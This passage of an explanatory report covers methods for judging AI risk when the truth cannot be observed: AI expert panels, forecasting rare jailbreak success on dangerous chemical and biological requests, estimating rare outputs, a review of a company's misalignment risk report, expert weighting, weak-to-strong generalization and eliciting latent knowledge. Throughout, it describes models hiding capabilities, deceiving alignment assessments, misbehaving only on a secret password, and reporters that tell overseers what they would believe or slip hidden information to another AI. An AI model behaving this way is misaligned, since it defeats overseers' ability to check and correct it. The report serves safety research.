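- **The ransomware study.** The panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers.
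- **A 2019 study of ice sheets and sea level.** Under strong warming, both models' median for 2050 was about 65 millimetres, compared with the experts' 120. For 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

GPT-5.1's closeness to group A shows that it reasons more like group A, but not that group A is right. The disagreements are largest for distant dates and open-ended quantities, which the human experts were also least certain about.

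One disagreement in the ransomware study came from a misunderstanding. The models estimated a ransom payment below the level without AI. Their written reasoning showed that most had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim pays nothing, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6 percent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to fix the question would have been much harder.

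A panel of language models is less diverse than it looks. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists read a summary of one another's views, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their final agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between models instead.

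### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

For some risks, developers can measure the behaviour directly but see too few cases to estimate the risk well. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it thousands of times. To get more information from each test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of different requests.

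Let Q(n) be the probability exceeded by only one request in n. For large n they assume

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most successful requests. Suppose −log Q is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000, so the most effective request in a thousand succeeds about 2 percent of the time. Each tenfold increase in requests halves the logarithm. At 10,000 requests it is 2, which means a success rate of 14 percent, and at 100,000 it is 1, which means 37 percent. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests could therefore predict that a much larger number would include one that often works.

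Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

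Unlike the cyber estimates, these forecasts concern something researchers can later count. But they assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so they would miss a model that behaves badly only when it sees signs of real use that no test contains.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, hopes to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal workings. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by the center's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tested ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word when that was too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. One approach searched for inputs that produce the word, then adjusted the estimate for how much more often the search found them than ordinary sampling would. Another fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's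 internal values on sampled inputs and used it to estimate the chance of values that none of those inputs had produced.

Searching for inputs and calculating from the model's internals both beat ordinary sampling, and searching worked better. The center is interested in calculating from the internals because searching would fail in some cases, such as when a model misbehaves only if the input contains a password that nobody can guess. An accurate calculation wouldn't require the password, but it would still require a precise description of both the inputs and the bad behaviour, which is easy to give for a single word and hard for "helps to cause a disaster".

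### Ranges instead of single numbers

Murray and colleagues want AI developers to have risk limits like those in aviation, where US regulators require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a limit is useful only if risk estimates are precise enough to compare with it. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90 percent range for a ransomware attack's chance of success ran from 0.4 to 15 percent, a factor of more than 30.

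Analysts can report less precise results. Murray and colleagues mention a proposal to assign each risk to a broad band spanning orders of magnitude, as well as mathematical methods that use probability intervals. They chose ordinary probabilities partly because intervals can make the calculations much harder.

An interval is enough for many decisions. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model that can solve Frog WAF gives criminals more than a 35 percent chance of success with malware. All five experts in the pilot would support adding them, so the developer doesn't need to know which group is right. If the threshold were 50 percent, the groups would disagree about whether to add them, and reporting the mean of 58 percent would hide the disagreement.

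### A company's claim that its risk is low

The best-known recent judgment about the risk from misaligned AI came from an argument and a review of it, rather than from a panel or benchmark. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low, and Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument for METR in October. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

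Their reasoning avoids the hardest inference, which is from a model's behaviour to its objective. If the model can't cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever its objective. The argument will stop working as models become more capable. It also depends on the models not hiding what they can do, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that they may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

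The case against hidden misalignment is harder to assess because it combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic considers severe and pervasive hidden misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and also unlikely based on its alignment assessment. It considers such misalignment somewhat unlikely based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and also somewhat unlikely based on how it trained these models. It concludes from all four that such misalignment is very unlikely.

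The claims strengthen one another less if they could fail for the same reason. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and two checks each miss a misaligned model one time in five but never raise a false alarm. If the checks fail independently, a model that passes both has a 0.4 percent chance of being misaligned. If they always miss the same models, the chance is 2.2 percent, the same as with one check. If a model could deceive the alignment assessment, its predecessors may well have done so too, and Anthropic's reassuring experience with them would then be flawed for the same reason.

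Jurkovic and colleagues could judge only what Anthropic had written down. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version could have been too confident.

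They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. To the extent that those methods would have produced the same reassuring report whether the risk was low or high, the report is not evidence that the risk is low.

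## Checking an answer when the truth cannot be seen

A check counts as evidence only if a wrong answer would probably have failed it. The table lists the checks available when nobody can judge the target directly, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Wrong answers that can still pass |
|---|---|
| Wait and observe the target | Those that go wrong only in other conditions |
| Score the experts on questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows | Those from experts whose skill does not carry over to the target |
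| Test a method on hard cases whose answers the testers withhold | Those from a method that fails on harder or different cases |
| Test a system on new requirements of the same kind as those used in training | Those that break a requirement nobody thought to include |
| Compare the answer with the judgments used to calculate it | Every other value in the compatible set |

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

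Risk analysts can rarely wait to learn the true value of the quantity they ask experts to estimate, so they also test the experts on seed variables, whose values the analysts know or soon will. Cooke's "classical model" weights each expert by the results of this test. Cooke and Goossens explain the model in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*.

As with the plume widths, an expert gives a 5 percent value, a median and a 95 percent value for each seed, and these divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the intervals in the proportions

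p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Let s₁ to s₄ be the actual proportions for N seeds. The analyst calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which grows as the two sets of proportions diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with correct probabilities would get a value at least this large by chance.

Suppose there are ten seeds. An expert scores 0.83 if one true answer falls below their 90 percent ranges, one falls above, and the other eight fall within, four on each side of the median. The score drops to 0.10 if two answers fall below the ranges and two above, and to 0.002 if three fall below and three above, with the rest still split evenly around the median. But an expert who gives absurdly wide ranges can still score 0.55, as long as half the answers lie on each side of the median.

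A separate information score penalises vagueness. It measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with a flat distribution over a range that covers all the experts' answers. The expert's weight is

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the panel's weighted average distribution the highest combined score. Calibration usually matters more because it varies more. An expert with scores of 0.83 and 1 gets about four times the weight of one with scores of 0.10 and 2. In the long run, experts can expect the most weight if they say what they really believe.

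Cooke and Goossens compared these performance weights with equal weights on 45 panels, with 521 experts in all. In 27 panels, performance weights had a higher combined score than both equal weights and the best single expert. In 15 others, performance weights gave all the weight to the best expert. Equal weights did best in one panel, and the best expert beat both kinds of weights in two others.

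Seeds can reveal a bias that most of a panel shares, which averaging would not remove. In the nuclear study's panel on how fast particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equal-weight median, so equal weights got a calibration score of only 0.001. One expert scored 0.52 and received all the weight. Weighting can't help if nobody on the panel does well, as happened in a panel on how radioactive material moves through soil.

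### Whether the weights help on other questions

Those comparisons use the same seeds to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) reports that Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily happen by chance.

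Cooke argued that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their average for heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the second's weight. The average for heads rises to 0.68, which leaves only 0.32 for the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so each test favours the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

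Cooke split the seed questions of 13 panels in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 tests. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of a result at least that strong would be only about 0.1 percent. Colson and Cooke later set the weights on about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42.

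Performance weights won because their distributions were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. On the withheld seeds, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. But in Colson and Cooke's panels their information score was about twice as high, which roughly halves the width of the 90 percent range. Someone who needs a precise forecast might accept worse calibration in exchange for a narrower range, but someone setting a safety limit might prefer the wider one. The tests are also poor at detecting overconfidence, because a panel with ten seeds leaves only two for each test.

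Cooke helped write all of these favourable analyses. Colson and Cooke report that Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng removed one seed at a time and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40 panels. Colson and Cooke also note that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those from the standard software.

Even if the method works on average, the weights for a particular panel may be unreliable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 seed questions, each of seven experts received all the weight with some groups and none with others.

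### From the seeds to the target

An expert might do well on the seeds through luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts did not differ in skill, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 percent of the scrambled panels' scores in only two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20, so some experts were better than others across the seeds. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the target if the differences had to do with the seeds themselves.

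One panel allowed a direct test because the actual values became known a year later. Property experts predicted rents for an investment firm's buildings, with rent indices for Dutch cities as seeds. In Cooke's split-half test of this panel, weights based on the indices had a calibration score of 0.35 on the building rents, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. They also gave narrower ranges. This is encouraging, but the seeds were very similar to the target.

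Other panels show how seeds can mislead:

- **Good calibration without useful knowledge.** A panel that predicted the opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange had a calibration score of 0.95, but its predictions were no better than the historical average.
- **Seeds that the experts knew little about.** A panel on space debris had to estimate how many particles entered orbit in particular past years. The experts had no such year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers looked random.
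- **Seeds that were easier than the target.** A panel on dike failures answered seeds about water levels around 2 metres above a baseline, but the target concerned levels above 3.5 metres. Someone can understand ordinary floods well and extreme ones badly.

Lorenz and Fritz used hidden benchmark scores as seeds for panels of language models, but this likewise did not show how well the panels could judge real crime.

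### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

AI developers have a similar problem when they can label easy cases correctly but not hard ones. They can train a model on the easy cases and hope that what it learns carries over to the hard ones. To test this, researchers use hard tasks whose answers they know but withhold during training.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak model stood in for human overseers and labelled questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a stronger model on its labels. They measured success by

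(student − weak) / (strong − weak),

where "student" is the accuracy of the model trained on weak labels, and "strong" is the accuracy of the same model trained on correct ones. If the weak model gets 60 percent right, the student 75 and the strong model 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on language tasks. This required changing the training to favor GPT-4's own confident answers over the labels. With ordinary training, students recovered only about 10 percent of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

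In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Training on easy questions usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement on hard questions that came from training on hard questions directly.

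Other methods, called unsupervised elicitation, use no labels and instead look for something inside the model that behaves like truth. One of them, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then looks for a weighted sum of the model's internal values that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores.

Confidence and consistency alone can't identify truth. A claim and its denial can't both be true, so scores that track truth are opposite for the two. But scores that track whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim can be just as confident and opposite, and so are scores that track falsehood, which are the truth scores reversed.

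*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes further successes from 2025. One unsupervised method searched for labels that were logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. When the training sets were small, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. In another study, truth detectors trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

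### Three difficulties that benchmarks leave out

Canavan and colleagues suspected that such results were too optimistic because real tasks have difficulties that the usual test data lack. They built data sets with three of these difficulties and tested several methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from easy statements about which of two numbers was larger.

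The first difficulty is that something other than truth may stand out more to the model. One experiment used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

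The problem also arose with features that nobody had added. When the researchers asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, except for a group of methods that combined many detectors. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method tracked how toxic the comments were about as closely as how explicit they were, or more closely.

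The second difficulty is that a training set may contain very few examples of what the overseer wants to find. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones, using sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the examples were safe. They measured the probability that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75. It was a detector trained on number comparisons instead of the unbalanced sets, and it scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

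Imbalanced training data did not always hurt. On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised methods did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right. The researchers' post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the unsupervised methods did poorly on the computer commands even with balanced data, partly because they picked up on features such as length.

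The third difficulty is that some questions have no answer the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments. A good method should give the value judgments scores near the middle. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both kinds of question would give 50 percent, and no method reached 60 percent, even though some judged the mathematics well. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

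Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many detectors, and training on easy labels and unlabelled hard cases together. Both sometimes helped, but no method reliably overcame the three difficulties. The unsupervised detectors did this poorly even though the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each detector's scale meant "true", which would be impossible on a real task with no known answers.

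The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, and they did not consider models that deliberately interfere with the method. They admit that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic.

Methods for inferring what overseers cannot judge directly may fail without anyone noticing, because they are most useful where nobody has correct answers to check them against. Suppose a company uses one to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The detector might seem to work until it misses something catastrophic.

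### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Researchers could count the errors caused by the character's opinion because they knew the correct solutions. If a model instead follows the overseer's own opinion, the overseer will see no errors. This is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows. It also arises with Christiano's two models of Alice, one honest and one that says what will satisfy the people scoring it.

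The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond in a room watched by a camera. A predictor model predicts what the camera will show, and a reporter model reads the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true. They could instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would conclude.

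The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever a person can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is still there.

In the terms used for rewards, both reporters belong to the compatible set, but they give different answers to the question that matters. More labelled examples of the same kind won't rule out the simulator, so developers have to make training favour the translator in some other way. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for ways to do this and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes to proposals that withstood all the counterexamples it had listed, but it found new counterexamples to those proposals.

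| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, since the simulator answers alike whenever the camera image is the same | The reporter uses that state as a source of randomness and picks any story that fits the image |
| Reject reporters that could easily be adapted to predict people's beliefs | The reporter is a simulator in a scrambled form that is hard to adapt |
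| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter passes information to the other AI in its wording, or in details that people can't check |
| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor's state | Sometimes fewer parts are needed to work out what a person will believe than what is true |
| Compress the state so that it answers questions but doesn't reveal what people will believe | The most compact version may itself come from simulating a person |

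Another proposal is to penalise sudden changes of answer. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, moving twice as fast each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses the movement. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator's answer hardly changes, but the simulator's answer suddenly switches to "the diamond is safe".

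But overseers would have to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed, and this may not work. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state and a large change to the world. The translator's answers would then jump more than the simulator's.

These counterexamples show possible failures, but not how common they are. Several assume that simulating a person is much simpler than translating, and the center acknowledges that some need further pessimistic assumptions. Whether ordinary training produces simulators is an empirical question.

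Evaluators could partly test this by hiding a second camera from everyone who labels the training data. A reporter that simulates people with one camera would be wrong whenever only the second camera shows the theft. The test would not cover thefts that neither camera shows. If the developers then used the second camera's footage for training, they might get a reporter that simulates people with two cameras.

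### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest testing AI systems on new requirements as well as new examples. They divide what people want into many requirements, which they call proxies, each with its own test cases, measure of loss and limit on average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement could limit collisions in rare hazards, and another could limit how far the car departs from normal human driving. Because each requirement has its own limit, driving more like a human on ordinary roads can't make up for too many collisions.

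Developers train the system on some requirements and keep others back. To check a finished system, they draw n new requirements at random, test it on k new cases for each, and accept it only if it stays within every limit. If losses range from 0 to 1, it is enough to have

k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²) and n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε.

A system then has at most a probability δ of passing if it exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements. With γ = 0.1 and both ε and δ at 5 percent, the developers need 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases. Reducing ε to 1 percent raises this to 600 requirements and 21,000 cases.

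It takes more data to measure how much worse the system does on new requirements than on those used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare the two using the average squared amount by which the system exceeds the limits. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. They prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of new requirements that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

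The guarantee requires developers to finish the system before they draw the new requirements. If they use the results to improve it or to choose between versions, they need to draw more requirements or adjust the calculation. The draws must also be independent, and the guarantee covers only the population they come from. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements could still omit an important one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could generate requirements, but warn that it might share the tested system's blind spots.

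Someone also has to measure the losses correctly, and the system must behave in use as it does during testing. If people score a reporter by what they can see, the human simulator meets every requirement that the direct translator meets.

The method checks a finished system, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements would be enough to produce a good one.

### Warning signs

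An assessor should be wary if:

- the seeds or test cases are easier than the target, or call for different knowledge;
- the only reported scores come from questions that the analysts also used to set the weights or fit the model;
- leaving out one expert or a few seeds changes the answer substantially;
- adding an irrelevant cue, such as someone's opinion, changes the method's answers;
- the method is as confident about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones;
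- the developers changed the system after seeing the test results and then reused the same test;
- the people who scored the tests had no more information than those who labelled the training data;
- nobody can say what result would have counted against the answer.
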